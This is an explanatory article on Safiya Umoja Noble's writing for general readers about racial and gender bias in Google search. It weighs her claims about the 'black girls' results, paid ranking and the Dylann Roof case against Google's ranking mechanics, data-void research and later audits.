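# Safiya Umoja Noble's articles for general readers on Google, search bias and misinformation

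## What Noble published, and how Google ranks pages

Safiya Umoja Noble is an American information scholar who argues that Google's search results reproduce racist and sexist stereotypes. She worked in advertising before becoming a researcher, and Noble (2012), in *What Search Engines Say About Women*, described herself as "a recovering urban advertising executive". She told the online outlet FOC Media (2025) that she returned to graduate school around 2008, when the recession hit. She completed her doctorate at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign in 2012 and joined the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 2014, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Safiya Noble*. By May 2018 she was an assistant professor at the University of Southern California's Annenberg School, according to Herold (2018), in *Schools Shouldn't Trust Google Search Because It Reinforces Racism,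 Researcher Argues*, for the newspaper *Education Week*. Her book *Algorithms of Oppression* came out the same year. In 2021, when she was back at UCLA, she received a MacArthur Fellowship, known in the press as a "genius grant". She now holds an endowed chair at UCLA and teaches gender studies, African American studies and information studies, according to the university's *Safiya U. Noble* page.

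Noble published seven pieces for general readers in magazines and newspapers between 2012 and 2020. At least three of them are extracts from her book.

### The articles

The earliest article came out in spring 2012 in *Bitch*, a non-profit magazine of feminist commentary on popular culture. In *Missed Connections*, a post on her own site, Noble (2012) described it as the public version of two years of dissertation research. She built the article around a classroom exercise in which her students imagined a girl who wants to read about Black history and identity, searched Google for "black girls" on her behalf, and found pornography at the top of the results. Noble also searched for "women's magazines" and gave up on page 11 without finding *Bitch*, while a search for "women athletes" returned rankings of the sexiest ones. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection and antitrust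 agency, had recently begun to look into Google's dominance, and the journalist Mathew Ingram had written that it would be hard to prove that a free service had injured consumers. Noble replied that this defined injury too narrowly, because a search engine can also harm people by misrepresenting them.

Almost five years later, on 15 January 2017, the *Chronicle of Higher Education*, the trade newspaper of American universities, published Noble's next article, "Google and the Misinformed Public". A jury had by then convicted Dylann Roof of murdering nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015, and Roof had written that a Google search shaped his views on race. Noble (2017) used the case to make a broader argument about search engines and social networks. She wrote that the public can examine how a library selects its holdings, whereas Google treats its ranking methods as trade secrets and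 gives no guidance on whether a result is reliable.

In 2018, after the book came out, magazines printed parts of it. *Wired* ran an extract titled "Social Inequality Will Not Be Solved By an App", which is also its thesis. *Time* ran another, "Google Has a Striking History of Bias Against Black Girls". In it, Noble traces her interest to a friend's casual remark in 2009. She partly blames demeaning results on the engineers who build the software, because they can complete a degree without studying the history of racial stereotypes. When she taught that history to engineering students at UCLA, she writes, they were stunned that nobody had raised it before. *Time* also published her "How Search Engines Amplify Hate — in Parkland and Beyond".

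Noble published two more pieces in 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic and the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. *The Loss Of Public Goods To Big Tech*, published in the magazine *Noema* on 2 July, covers the technology industry as a whole, with little on search. Noble lists Google among six companies that, by her figures, avoided $155.3 billion in taxes between 2010 and 2019, while newsrooms, libraries and schools went short of money. She also objects to the sale of surveillance tools to the police, and to social networks that sent home the people who screened for disinformation and relied on software instead.

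*OneZero*, a technology publication on Medium, ran "The Enduring Anti-Black Racism of Google Search" in the same year. Its editors said they ran it then because many Americans were using Google to try to understand racism after Floyd's murder, but the text is again an extract from the 2018 book. In it, Noble disputes the idea that technology companies employ few Black people because too few are qualified. She argues that prescribing programming lessons for Black girls as the remedy is an excuse that makes future employees responsible for a problem that lies with present employers.

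An extract leaves much of its evidence in the book and becomes dated along with it, whereas an op-ed has to make its full case within a page or two and usually relies on recent facts. Noble collected her search data up to 2016, so the *OneZero* extract was not evidence of what Google would show readers in 2020, whatever its title implied. The *Time* and *OneZero* extracts also share whole passages, including a tally of words from one page of results and the story of a teenager's image search in 2016, so citing both as separate evidence counts the same searches twice.

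Six of the seven pieces, with the thesis of each:

| Date | Outlet | Thesis | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2012 | *Bitch* | Commercial search engines present women, and women of colour above all, through pornography and stereotypes. | Original article |
| 15 January 2017 | *Chronicle of Higher Education* | Google and Facebook spread misinformation by secret methods and should answer to the public for it. | Original article |
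| 2018 | *Wired* | An app will not solve social inequality. | Book extract |
| 2018 | *Time* | Search results carry old stereotypes of Black women into a new medium, and the industry employs too few people who would notice. | Book extract |
| 2 July 2020 | *Noema* | Large technology companies profit from crises while they drain the public institutions that a society needs. | Original article |
| 2020 | *OneZero* | Racism in search results follows from how companies hire and design, and training programmes for the young will not cure it. | Book extract |

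Noble seems to have stopped writing opinion articles after that. As of November 2025, *Writings by Dr. Safiya Noble*, the list on her website, included none later than 2020. She still gives interviews for general audiences. The most recent is *Is A.I. Going to Murder Us?* (Harriot, 2026), a September 2026 video interview about the dangers of artificial intelligence. Her criticism of chatbots builds on her criticism of search engines. In *The Questions For AI*, an interview from around December 2025, she told Wakelee-Lynch that a search engine at least presents its information in ranked order, while a chatbot offers a single answer as if it were the best of human knowledge.

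### How Google fills a results page

Noble's complaints about Google mostly concern the first page of results, and she notes in *OneZero* that people seldom look past it. Several separate systems fill that page, so a complaint about one may not apply to another.

Most of the results page consists of organic results, which are links that Google ranks by its own estimate of relevance and quality, not by payment. Google describes search as having three stages. First, programs called crawlers follow links from known pages to new ones and download what they find. Google then analyses the text, images and video on each page and stores this information in a very large database called an index. Finally, when somebody types a query, Google searches the index for matching pages and ranks them. Some pages never reach this last stage because Google does not crawl or index them.

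The most basic sign of relevance, according to Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results*, is that a page contains the words of the query. Millions of pages may pass that test, so Google also needs some measure of a page's standing. Its original measure was PageRank, which the company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, published in 1998. A link from one page to another counts as a vote, and a vote from a page with a high score counts for more. If pages T1 to Tn link to page A, then

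PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T1)/C(T1) + … + PR(Tn)/C(Tn)]

Here C(T) is the number of links out of page T, and d is a damping factor, usually 0.85. A page with a score of 4 that links to ten others passes 0.34 to each of them. Because every score depends on other scores, the computer starts from a guess and repeats the calculation until the scores settle.

The PageRank formula does not measure what a page is about or whether it is true. The MacArthur Foundation credits Noble with showing that Google's ranking methods derive from the Library of Congress classification, a nineteenth-century scheme for shelving books by subject. This can be true only as a loose comparison, because PageRank uses links and has no subject headings.

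Google still uses a much-altered version of PageRank, but as one system among many. It lists others that interpret the meaning of a query, favour fresh pages when news breaks, or filter out spam. Google made several large changes while Noble was running her searches. Panda, in 2011, favoured original, higher-quality content. Penguin, in 2012, acted against manipulated links, and Hummingbird, in August 2013, was a general overhaul. Google therefore processed the same query with different systems in 2011 and 2014, and its current guides describe neither version exactly.

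Google says that its relevance signals are not designed to analyse subjective concepts such as a page's viewpoint, and offers this as a reassurance. Noble agrees about the facts but sees them as the defect, writing in *Bitch* that the calculations behind search "do not take social context into account".

Google chooses search advertisements through a new auction for each search, in which advertisers bid on keywords. It first gathers every advertisement whose keywords match the query, then drops the ineligible ones, such as those aimed at another country. It scores the rest by Ad Rank, which combines the bid, the quality of the advertisement, the context of the search and the likely effect of extras such as additional links. Advertisements that score too low do not appear. Google tells its customers that the highest bidder can lose. If Ad Rank were simply the bid multiplied by a quality score,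 for example, an advertiser who bid $1 with a score of 8 would beat one who bid $2 with a score of 3.

Google labels these links as advertising and says that buying them does nothing for a site's organic rank. Noble's articles sometimes blur the distinction between paid and unpaid results. In *Bitch* she wrote that Hearst, the publisher of *Cosmopolitan*, has the money to buy its way to the top, and she drew on a 2010 report by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog for the claim that Google moves paying advertisers up the page. Her method in the *Time* extract is more careful. She examined the top unpaid link and the first paid one separately, the latter in what was then a column on the right. Google's denial deserves some suspicion because the company is describing its own conduct, but Noble reports no test that contradicts it. Money can also help a site in other ways. In the same passage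 about Hearst, she points out that the company owns many publications and can link them to one another so that each pushes the others up.

Such linking is a form of search engine optimisation, the practice of designing pages and links so that a site ranks higher among the organic results. Noble gives her fullest account of it in *OneZero*. Site owners find out which phrases the public is likely to type, partly with the keyword tools that Google provides for advertisers, and build pages around them. They then target longer variations, called "long tail keywords", which each attract fewer searchers with a more specific interest. By her account, the pornography industry is among the most sophisticated users of these methods. Harmless sites can rank highly too. The fan site of a British rock band called Black Girls reached the first page of results for that phrase, which she attributes to the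 band's following and possibly to optimisation. Google counters the cruder techniques, for example by limiting the credit that a site can gain from a domain name that exactly matches a query.

Autocomplete, the phrases Google suggests as a user types, draws on other people's searches rather than web pages. Google says it looks for common queries that match the first few words, and considers the user's language, location and past searches, along with what is currently popular. In an example from Google's longer explanation, "best star trek" leads to "series" and "episodes" because those are common ways to finish the phrase. An offensive suggestion is therefore evidence about what people type and what Google allows, whereas an offensive organic result is evidence about what people publish and how Google ranks it.

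Two people who enter the same words may also see different pages. "Football" brings up the Chicago Bears in Chicago and the Premier League in London. Language, device, search history and the filter for explicit material can also change the results. So can the date. Soon after an earthquake, a search for "earthquake" brings up news instead of the usual advice on preparing for one. Noble warned her readers from the start that results vary. When her students saw the results for "black girls", they checked that nobody had logged in to Gmail on the classroom computer. She taught in the Midwest and thought the region might have affected the results. In one semester Black Girls Rock!, a charity for young women, rose to the first page while it was promoting a television special. Years later, she writes in *Time*, people in her audiences would run the search on their phones as she spoke, and were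 horrified on some days and less concerned on others.

A screenshot of search results records what one person saw at one moment. To learn what people generally see, researchers need a search audit, a study that runs a fixed set of queries under recorded conditions and classifies the results.

For many queries, Google now places an AI Overview, a machine-written answer, above all the links. According to a July post under Techdirt's *algorithm* tag, a Munich court in 2026 treated such an answer as Google's own content rather than a list of other people's pages, and temporarily barred the company from spreading false claims about two publishers through it.

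## The dispute over results for "black girls"

In the Time extract, Noble counts the sexual words on one first page of results for "black girls", a query she first tried in 2009. She finds 17, including a vulgar word for the vagina four times, "sugary" twice, and "teen", "hot" and "porn star" once each, although her query contained nothing sexual. Several of the 17 probably come from a single link, because "sugary" and the vulgar word are both in the name of a site that topped the results in her classroom.

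Noble found similar results for other women. In *Bitch*, she reported that searches for "Latinas" and "Asian women" led to pornography, dating and fetish sites, while "black women" brought up sites about angry Black women and articles claiming to explain why Black women are less attractive. In 2013 she ran searches on Asian, Asian Indian, Latina and white girls, and concluded that the results commercialised them, sexualised them or made them into curiosities. She gives no counts for these searches in *Time*, so a reader cannot tell whether the results for Black girls were worse than those for white girls, or by how much.

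Two of her later examples come from image searches that other people made famous in 2016. Kabir Alli, an 18-year-old in Virginia, posted a video in which a search for "three black teenagers" produced police mugshots and one for "three white teenagers" produced smiling groups. Twitter users shared it nearly 65,000 times within days, according to a *USA Today* story carried by the television station KREM. Bonnie Kamona, a student, searched for "unprofessional hairstyles for work" and got pictures of Black women, while the same search with "professional" returned pictures of blonde white women.

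Noble gives several explanations for such results and rarely says how much each one matters. One is that Google depends on advertising, and pornographers spend money and skill on search engine optimisation. Another is that the stereotypes are much older than the web. She names the Jezebel, the Sapphire and the Mammy, stock figures of the promiscuous, the angry and the servile Black woman. A third is that Google employs few people who would notice the problem. In 2016 its staff was 2 per cent Black, and Noble told the *USA Today* reporter that technology companies do not run the test searches that African Americans run.

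These explanations imply different patterns in the results. If optimisation is the cause, the top places should go to whoever invests most in them, and the sites in those places should change over time. If old stereotypes are the cause, every search engine should show similar results. Staffing can explain only why nobody corrected the results sooner. The historian Marie Hicks, who reviewed the book for American Scientist (2018), put the advertising explanation most strongly, writing that Google earns its money from advertisements and so has a financial stake in the objectification of Black women. This explanation fits the paid column better than the rest of the page. By Noble's account, Google allowed explicit advertisements until 2014, but it earns nothing when somebody clicks an organic link.

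### One query from 2010 to 2018

The query "black girls" has the longest record of results. Noble writes that in one year's class, a pornographic site ranked first, with a rival below it. A year later the first site had closed and the rival had taken its place. She saw a market in which high rankings go to businesses that can afford to keep them, and the turnover does look like competition in search optimisation. Black Girls Rock! rose in the results during the semester when she wrote the article, but this gave her little comfort because few organisations can advertise their web address on television.

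Google's results then changed. An update dated 15 April 2012 reports that pornography is no longer the main source of information about Black girls. It links the change to Noble's research and the article's publication, and ends "Thanks, Google." Noble apparently wrote the update, although the surviving copy carries a reader's name. Six years later, in Time, she was more cautious, writing that she could not say the article had any definite influence and that the change came about five months after publication. The article appeared in a spring issue, so a change five months later is hard to reconcile with an update dated April, unless the results changed twice. The Markup (2020), a newsroom that investigates technology companies, reports that Google fixed the problem quickly but made no official statement. Google was overhauling its ranking in those years, so the timing alone is weak evidence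 that Noble caused the change.

In an interview from about 2013, *Do Google search results reflect racial bias?*, Noble told Chamberlain that the results for "black girls" had changed but that many sites and advertisements on the first page were still highly sexualised.

By February 2018 Google's results for "black girls" were mostly harmless, which led to a dispute. Noble had posted a link to her book's Amazon page, where the blurb said that a search for "black girls" was likely to bring up "Big Booty" and other explicit terms, and that results for "white girls" were "radically different". Alexander Magoun, a historian at the History Center of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), tried both searches. *In Search of Black and White*, by the journalist Andrew Ferguson, lists the results he saw for "black girls": the programming school Black Girls Code, a dance compilation,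 a video of a fight, two newspaper articles about the troubles of Black girls, and Black Girls Rock! The results for "white girls" were all about the 2016 film *White Girl*. Magoun tweeted from the IEEE History Center's account that the searches "don't quite match" the thesis, and called some image results "arguably far worse".

Noble replied that she had written the book over several years, that search results are dynamic, and that her thesis did not depend on comparing two of them. She asked whether Magoun had read the book, and he said he was responding to the Amazon description. Other users then called him a sexist and a racist, and some wanted him fired. The next day he apologised for "unprofessional & disrespectful remarks" about a book he had not read, and Noble accepted. Gizmodo (2018) reported that the IEEE later deleted the apology and the other tweets because he had posted them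 all without authorisation.

Ferguson thought that Magoun had, at worst, used his employer's account to give a personal opinion. He wrote that in other circumstances people would have called the tweet a fact check, and that Noble had herself circulated the claim Magoun tested. Her supporters saw a man dismissing a Black woman's scholarship without reading it. Flaherty (2018), in *Inside Higher Ed*, reported that some scholars called the comments dismissive, inappropriate or racist. Noble told Gizmodo that the episode "symbolizes" how often people dismiss research by women of colour. Colin Rhinesmith, a scholar quoted in Digital Humanities Now's *Sexism, Twitter, and ‘Algorithms of Oppression’ (Round-Up)*, asked other men to stop questioning women of colour and to consider that they themselves might be wrong.

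Magoun was right about the blurb, which was in the present tense and years out of date. He had no evidence about 2009 or 2011, and Noble says in *Time* that Google had since changed the results. Rhinesmith's advice may be good guidance on how to treat colleagues, but it can't be used to determine what was on a results page. Because results are dynamic, as Noble points out, Magoun's single search doesn't disprove her account, but this also limits what anyone can infer from a single search of hers.

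### The reflection argument

Google usually answers complaints like Noble's by saying that search results mirror what is on the web and so carry no endorsement from the company. In its statement on the teenagers, which HuffPost UK's *Three Black Teenagers* (2016) prints in full, Google called image results "a reflection of content from across the web" and said that they depend on how often types of image appear and how people describe them. It added that the results "don't reflect Google's own opinions or beliefs". In January 2017 the American broadcaster NPR asked Google what responsibility it had for hate speech in search. According to the story as WGBH (2017) carried it, Google answered that it does not endorse the views of hate sites, that search is "a reflection" of what is on the internet, and that it removes results only in limited cases such as illegal content, malware and spam.

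The Guardian opinion article *The ‘three black teenagers’ search shows it is society, not Google* (2016) explains the mechanism in more detail than Google did. Google matches the query to descriptions, known as alt tags, that photographers and editors attach to pictures. It neither takes nor labels the pictures itself. Most pictures of three teenagers come from news sites or from stock-photo agencies, which sell cheerful images to advertisers. Advertisers buy more pictures of white models, partly because white people are the majority and partly because companies fear their customers' prejudices. News sites publish a great deal about Black suspects. The article cites a study by the campaign group Color of Change, in which Black people made up 51 per cent of those arrested for violent crime in New York City but received 75 per cent of the news coverage of arrests. Because there are few stock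 photographs of Black teenagers, mugshots appear higher in the results.

The hairstyle search partly supports this account. Many of the pictures of Black women came from blogs and articles protesting against racist attitudes to hair, a point that KREM's story credits to the *Guardian*. A system that matches words will return a page that criticizes a phrase because the page contains that phrase. The results therefore reflect what is on the web in a sense, but they also illustrate Noble's complaint that search calculations ignore social context.

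If results simply reflect what is on the web, competing search engines should return similar results. The evidence from 2016 is thin and mixed. HuffPost UK noted similar pictures of the teenagers on Bing. The *USA Today* story, however, reports that "black grandma" led to pornographic videos on Google, while Bing and Yahoo returned a public-television documentary and a style of boot. On Google, "white grandma" led to a bread recipe and a bakery. All three engines were searching the same web, so for that query at least, the pornography was partly due to Google's ranking or filtering. A few queries are weak evidence, however. Ulloa, Richter and colleagues (2022) used a much sounder design to study gender in *Representativeness and face-ism*, running neutral and gendered image queries on Google, Bing, Baidu and Yandex from three locations in two waves.

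Noble and her critics also disagree about how much other content Google could have shown. LaToya Shambo, who runs the marketing firm Black Girl Digital, told The Markup that pornographers had probably made content for the phrase more effectively than anyone writing for young Black women, and that there was "just not enough editorial content" for Google to show. Noble answered that there were many Black communities online and that search engines failed to pick them up. The later results partly support Noble, since Black Girls Rock! already existed when pornography held the top places, but nobody has counted how many such pages Google had to choose from in 2010.

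Her main reply, in KREM's story, was to ask, "If Google is not responsible for its algorithm, who is?" After Alli's video spread, one of his followers posted new results, with more wholesome pictures of Black teenagers and a "criminal" image among the white ones. In *Time*, Noble describes a pattern in which Google denies responsibility and then turns out to be able to adjust the results. She had made a similar point in *Bitch*, noting that Google kept certain neo-Nazi sites out of its results in France and Germany because the law there required it. For the query "Jew", which brought up antisemitic pages, it offered Americans only a disclaimer and the advice to search for "Jews" or "Jewish people" instead.

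In WNYC Studios' *The Hidden Biases of Search Engine Algorithms*, the interviewer asked whether the algorithm might accurately reflect how society sees Black girls. Noble agreed that such stereotypes are centuries old, but said that audiences could more easily recognise a Hollywood film as subjective than search results. In a Pew Research Center survey, 73 per cent of search users said that most or all of what they found was accurate.

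Google and Noble therefore disagree less about where the material comes from than about whether Google has a duty to change rankings when it can. Danny Sullivan, who founded the trade publication Search Engine Land, took a middle position in KREM's story. He thought Google was reflecting society's problems, but that it could return more positive images for a general query such as "black teenagers" without hiding mugshots from people who ask for them. Google can fix a results page once somebody points it out, but in its defence, it may be unable to find every page that needs fixing among some two trillion searches a year. By 2020 Google had moved somewhat towards Noble's position. Its spokesperson told The Markup that biases in the wider culture can become enshrined in its algorithms and cause harm, and that a permanent team worked on the problem.

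### Whether money buys rank

Noble's remark about Hearst implied a factual claim, that companies can pay for a higher organic position. She also asked in *Bitch* whether readers should accept that "information" about women goes to the highest bidder. Google has long denied that companies can buy a higher organic position. On a former help page, which Search Engine Land's *No, Buying Ads Still Won’t Help You With Google’s Free Listings* preserves, it told site owners that joining its advertising programmes neither helps nor hurts their ranking.

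Much of the disagreement comes from confusing buying advertisements with paying for optimisation. An advertiser pays Google for a labelled link. A site owner can also pay writers, programmers and consultants to improve the site's ranking in the unpaid results, and none of that money goes to Google. Noble made this distinction in the interview with Chamberlain, where she discussed the money and technical skill behind optimised sites separately from the pornographic advertisements.

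Her remark about Hearst is better supported in this form. In a document on a British government website, Google explains that it uses a whole site's reputation as a ranking signal, so the same content will rank higher on a more reputable site, all else being equal. A rich publisher can afford to build that reputation, and each new page then benefits from it. Google does penalise some ways of exploiting the signal, under a policy it added in 2024.

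Urman and Makhortykh (2022), in *Foreign beauties want to meet you*, provide some evidence on whether advertising helps a site appear in organic results. They combined 242 national, ethnic, regional and religious terms with seven words such as "women", "boys" and "people", and ran the resulting 1,694 queries on nine days in July and August 2020 through servers in Washington and Dublin. They saved the first page of results each time and checked how often advertisers' sites also appeared among the organic links. In the American sample, advertisers' sites made up 2.9 per cent of organic links for queries that attracted advertisements and 2.3 per cent for other queries, a statistically significant difference. In the Irish sample, the figures were 0.06 and 0.05 per cent, and the difference was not significant.

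Urman and Makhortykh call this preliminary evidence of a connection. It is weak evidence that payment raises rank, because a dating company that advertises on "Ukrainian women" also has good reason to optimise its pages for that phrase. A better test would track sites as they start and stop buying advertisements and compare them with similar sites that never advertise. If the advertisers' organic positions did not change, that would refute Noble's suggestion of paid placement but not her argument about optimisation.

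### Later audits

The Markup published the most direct follow-up to Noble's searches in July 2020. Its reporters typed "Black girls" into Google's Keyword Planner, which suggests search phrases to advertisers, and got 435 suggestions. Google's filter flagged 203 of them, or 47 per cent, as adult, and many of the rest would also have led to pornography. Most suggestions for Latina and Asian girls, and for boys of the same groups, were also pornographic. "White girls" and "White boys" produced no suggestions.

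Google said that its filter had not worked as intended and removed the terms. It did not explain the empty lists for white children. Those lists could be empty because Google had blocked the phrases or because the phrases had no sexual associations, so the contrast between the groups is harder to interpret than it looks. The tool is also part of Google's advertising system, and an ordinary search for "Black girls" at the time returned Black Girls Rock! and Black Girls Code. Eight years after correcting the public results, Google had left the same association in the tool it offered to advertisers.

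In 2013, Latanya Sweeney of Harvard found racial differences in the advertisements that appeared with searches for people's names. According to KREM, names associated with Black people brought up advertisements suggesting an arrest in 81 to 86 per cent of cases on one website and 92 to 95 per cent on another. Names associated with white people brought up more neutral advertisements. Google replied that advertisers choose their own keywords, and one advertiser said it had no technology for connecting a name with a race.

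Urman and Makhortykh found that over 80 per cent of the advertisements in their audit appeared beside results for queries about women, and over 90 per cent led to dating or "mail-order bride" sites. The query "Ukrainian females" returned the most, at about seven a page. Most of the heavily advertised queries drew less public interest than randomly chosen ones without advertisements, so popularity did not explain where the advertisements appeared.

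For the organic results, the researchers trained a language model on the text of the pages and measured how closely group names were associated with words about sex, dating and appearance. In the American sample, 38.7 per cent of the group terms associated with women had a very high share of sexual associations, compared with none of those associated with men. The Irish figures were closer, at 36.8 and 24.2 per cent. The researchers conclude that Google sexualises women from the global South and East most. The advertisements support this conclusion better than the organic results, where "Luxembourger", "Dutch" and "Scandinavian" headed the Irish list.

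The audit's findings on race complicate Noble's argument. "Black" had comparatively few strong sexual associations, and Urman and Makhortykh write that in their samples the pattern followed nationality, not ethnicity or religion. They also cite the improved results for "Black girls" as proof that Google can remove such material when it chooses to, and argue that it should do the same for other women. This supports Noble's view of Google's responsibility but suggests that her best-known example no longer held in 2020. The audit could not show whether Google's ranking exaggerated what was on the web or simply reproduced it.

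The Markup mentions Brazilian researchers who found in 2016 that image searches for "beautiful woman" were far more likely to return pictures of white people, while searches for "ugly woman" were far more likely to return pictures of Black and Asian people. DW's *'Racy' women on Google image search* compares results for "Brazilian women" with results for the same words in Portuguese, and connects the sexualised pictures with a foreign, English-speaking audience. More recent audits include *Finding the white male* (2024), on gender and race bias in political searches, and *Invisible in Search?* (2025), on how Google depicts Holocaust victims.

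An audit would seriously weaken Noble's claim about race if it ran matched queries on Black and white girls at the same time, under the same filter settings, and found the results equally sexualised. If the pages available for each phrase fully accounted for any difference, that would seriously weaken her claim about Google's role. Researchers could run both tests on today's results but not on those from 2009 to 2012, because no public archive of past search results exists.

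## The dispute over search and misinformation

The lack of an archive also makes it hard to check Noble's most serious charge against Google, that its results can contribute to murder. She made it in her *Chronicle* article of January 2017, when Google was already facing complaints about hateful results. A month earlier, Fortune (2016) had reported that Google returned Holocaust-denial pages for "did the holocaust happen", a question that autocomplete offered to anyone who typed the first few letters. A Google spokesperson suggested that the company would leave those results as they were.

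### The argument in the *Chronicle*

Noble writes that because Google's ranking method is secret, outsiders can be sure only that people design it and that profit drives it. The results nevertheless look impartial, and they lack the context that a teacher, a professor or a book would once have supplied. She argues that some users therefore come away with false beliefs, which weaken democracy and occasionally lead to deaths.

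Noble supports the last step with the case of Dylann Roof. Roof wrote in an online manifesto that the case of Trayvon Martin, a Black teenager whom the neighbourhood watch volunteer George Zimmerman shot dead in 2012, prompted him to type "black on White crime" into Google. He wrote that he reached the website of the Council of Conservative Citizens, a white supremacist group, where he read page after page about white murder victims, and that he had "never been the same since that day". Noble lists what his search did not return, including the work of scholars of race and FBI figures showing that white Americans commit most of the violence against white Americans.

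How much Noble blames the search is less clear. She offers the Charleston murders as an example of deadly misinformation, but she also writes that Roof's search results "bolstered his already racist outlook". Other writers went further in blaming search. Eight days after her article, the Southern Poverty Law Center's *How Google's Search Results Helped Miseducate and Radicalize a Racist Mass Murderer* (2017) said Roof came from a home that was not racist, and attributed his radicalisation at least partly to Google's algorithm. A magazine feature by the education project Learning for Justice called such results a "gateway to hate" and added the theory of the filter bubble, in which personalised results keep showing people what they already believe.

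### Three claims about Roof

These accounts combine the claims that the results for the phrase were bad, that Roof saw the results he described, and that those results radicalised him. Each claim needs different evidence.

There is good evidence that the results were bad. NPR ran the search in December 2016 and January 2017 and, in a story carried by WGBH, reported several white supremacist websites near the top. A post from the conservative site Daily Wire came first, and New Nation News, a racist site, came second. *American Renaissance*, a magazine that publishes pseudo-scientific claims of Black inferiority, was also in the top five. The first page also included a forum on the neo-Nazi site The Daily Stormer and an article from The Root, an online magazine for Black readers. Autocomplete suggested the whole phrase after NPR typed "black on". The philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote writes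 in *Search Engines, White Ignorance, and the Social Epistemology of Technology* (2024) that Noble had found similar sites in 2015. When he repeated the search in 2022, those sites had gone and several pages debunked their claims.

It is harder to establish what Roof himself saw. NPR found nothing from the Council of Conservative Citizens, but it searched more than three years after Roof, whose search court documents date to around 2013. The Council's site did appear in Noble's 2015 searches, but if she ran them after the murders, news coverage of the manifesto may have helped it appear. Results also vary between people on the same day. When researchers looked into another hate group for DFRLab's *Notorious hate group website displayed prominently in Google search results* (2022), some of them got the group's own web address and others did not.

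Roof told the FBI much the same story as he told in the manifesto, but both accounts come from him, so a reviewer for the London School of Economics (LSE, 2019) was right to write "allegedly". Roof's story is plausible, because the Council was publishing articles about Black crime in 2012, but only his browsing history or Google's logs could confirm it.

The claim that the results radicalised him is the weakest of the three. By his own account, Roof had read the Wikipedia article on the shooting and decided that Zimmerman was in the right before he searched for "black on White crime", a phrase that already assumed a pattern. He told the FBI that "for some reason" the article had made him type it. The strongest statement that the internet changed him came from his lawyer, David Bruck, who told the jury that every bit of Roof's motivation came from things he saw there. Bruck was trying to reduce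 his client's blame, and Roof was writing propaganda, so both had reasons to describe a sudden conversion.

Noble seems to accept part of this. According to Pacific Standard's *Dylann Roof's Fateful Google Search*, she does not necessarily assume that better results would have prevented the massacre, and Roof may well have scrolled until he found what he wanted. But in a 2021 interview with NPR Illinois she gave a stronger version, in which Roof searched to find out who Martin and Zimmerman were and "very quickly" fell into white supremacist websites. This version leaves out Wikipedia and the loaded phrase, and in it an innocent question leads straight to hate sites, which is not what Roof described.

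### Data voids

Noble attributes the bad results to profit. In *Data Voids* (May 2018), Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, and the researcher danah boyd offered an explanation that does not need a profit motive. They define a data void as a search term for which the relevant material is scarce, missing or deeply problematic. A search engine can rank only the pages that exist. For "basketball" it has a vast number to choose from, but for Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people, it has little beyond automatically generated weather and property pages. Anyone who wrote a few pages containing that name and did a little search engine optimisation could reach the top of the results.

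People with an agenda can exploit this. They choose a phrase that hardly anyone else uses and publish pages containing it. Then they spread the phrase on talk radio, in forums or through edits to Wikipedia, so that curious people will look it up. The search engine returns the only pages that contain the phrase, all from one side. Golebiewski and boyd call "black on white crime" a classic case, because before the murders nobody outside white supremacist circles built websites around it. Coverage of Roof's manifesto then brought in other pages, and white nationalists switched to a different wording. If this is right, the results Roof saw in about 2013 were probably worse than the ones NPR saw.

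A search engine with no advertisements would have the same problem with "black on white crime", because the FBI does not publish its figures under that white supremacist slogan. The LSE reviewer presumed that white nationalist sites pay Google more than the FBI does or work harder at optimisation. Optimisation is consistent with the data-void account, which explains the results without payment. Few companies can have wanted to advertise beside "black on white crime", so the profit motive explains those results much less well than it explains the results for "black girls".

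The theory is convenient for search companies, one of which employed both Golebiewski and boyd, but it does not fully excuse the companies. Autocomplete can lead people towards a void, as it did in NPR's test. Bing's suggestions after "black on white" included "violence skyrocketing". Golebiewski and boyd argue that deleting bad pages would not help, because new ones would fill the gap, and that somebody has to write better pages.

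Data voids also open suddenly when news breaks. Hardly anyone had searched for Sutherland Springs, a small town in Texas, before a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. Within hours, people on Twitter and Reddit were linking the gunman to Antifa, the militant anti-fascist movement, and they got "Antifa" into search suggestions. *Newsweek* then ran a headline attributing the claim to far-right media, but the results page cut it off after "'Antifa' Responsible for Sutherland Springs Murders". Golebiewski and boyd put Parkland, the Florida town where a gunman killed 17 people at a school in February 2018, in the same category. Noble used that shooting as the main example in her second *Time* article, which accuses search engines of amplifying hate. Both explanations can hold here, because a search engine that fills a data void with rumours also amplifies them.

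Data voids are rare, even among searches that people promote on social media. In *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) collected 1.4 million queries from posts that urged people to search for something, and ran them all in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. Their model classed between 0.44 and 1.16 per cent of the results pages as low-quality data voids. Google showed a banner warning that results might be unreliable on only about 0.02 per cent of pages in the first two rounds and on none in the third. The banner seems to have disappeared in August 2024, although the average quality of the results had barely changed. This supports Noble's complaint that results come without guidance on their reliability, since Google apparently withdrew the limited guidance it had built.

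### Search as classification

Habgood-Coote keeps most of Noble's criticism but changes its target. Philosophers often treat a search engine as a witness and a bad result as a false statement. He thinks a search engine is closer to a library catalogue, which sorts material by subject and can mislead even when every item in it is accurate. For example, a shelf marked "Britain" that holds only books about England gives a distorted picture of Britain, however good the books are.

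This works well for "black girls", where the pornographic pages made few factual claims but misrepresented the subject. It is as if Google had silently added "porn" to the query. In the Roof case, the pages contained falsehoods, and their place on the first page of results made them look more credible. Autocomplete matters because it steers people's curiosity towards some questions and away from others.

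Habgood-Coote then places the blame mainly outside Google. He borrows the philosopher Charles Mills's idea of "white ignorance", a social system that keeps people from seeing racial hierarchy and its history. The system works through false information, demeaning images and people's sense of which questions are worth asking. Search engines take in the products of such a society and influence what its members believe and do, so Habgood-Coote concludes that correcting results one at a time will not be enough. His own searches in 2022 give this some support. Years after Google had corrected the results for "black girls", about half the first page for the French equivalent, "filles noires", was pornographic.

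This fits well with data voids, which also begin with what people write and search for. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, boyd later connected them with academic work on ignorance, including ignorance created by deliberately polluting what others can find. Habgood-Coote's account is difficult to test, however. He writes that once we accept that white ignorance exists, we should not be surprised that any given source of knowledge contributes to it, but this gives no way to measure how much search contributes. He also cites Roof as an extreme case of search guiding violence, and so relies on the causal claim with the least evidence.

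### Whether searching spreads false beliefs

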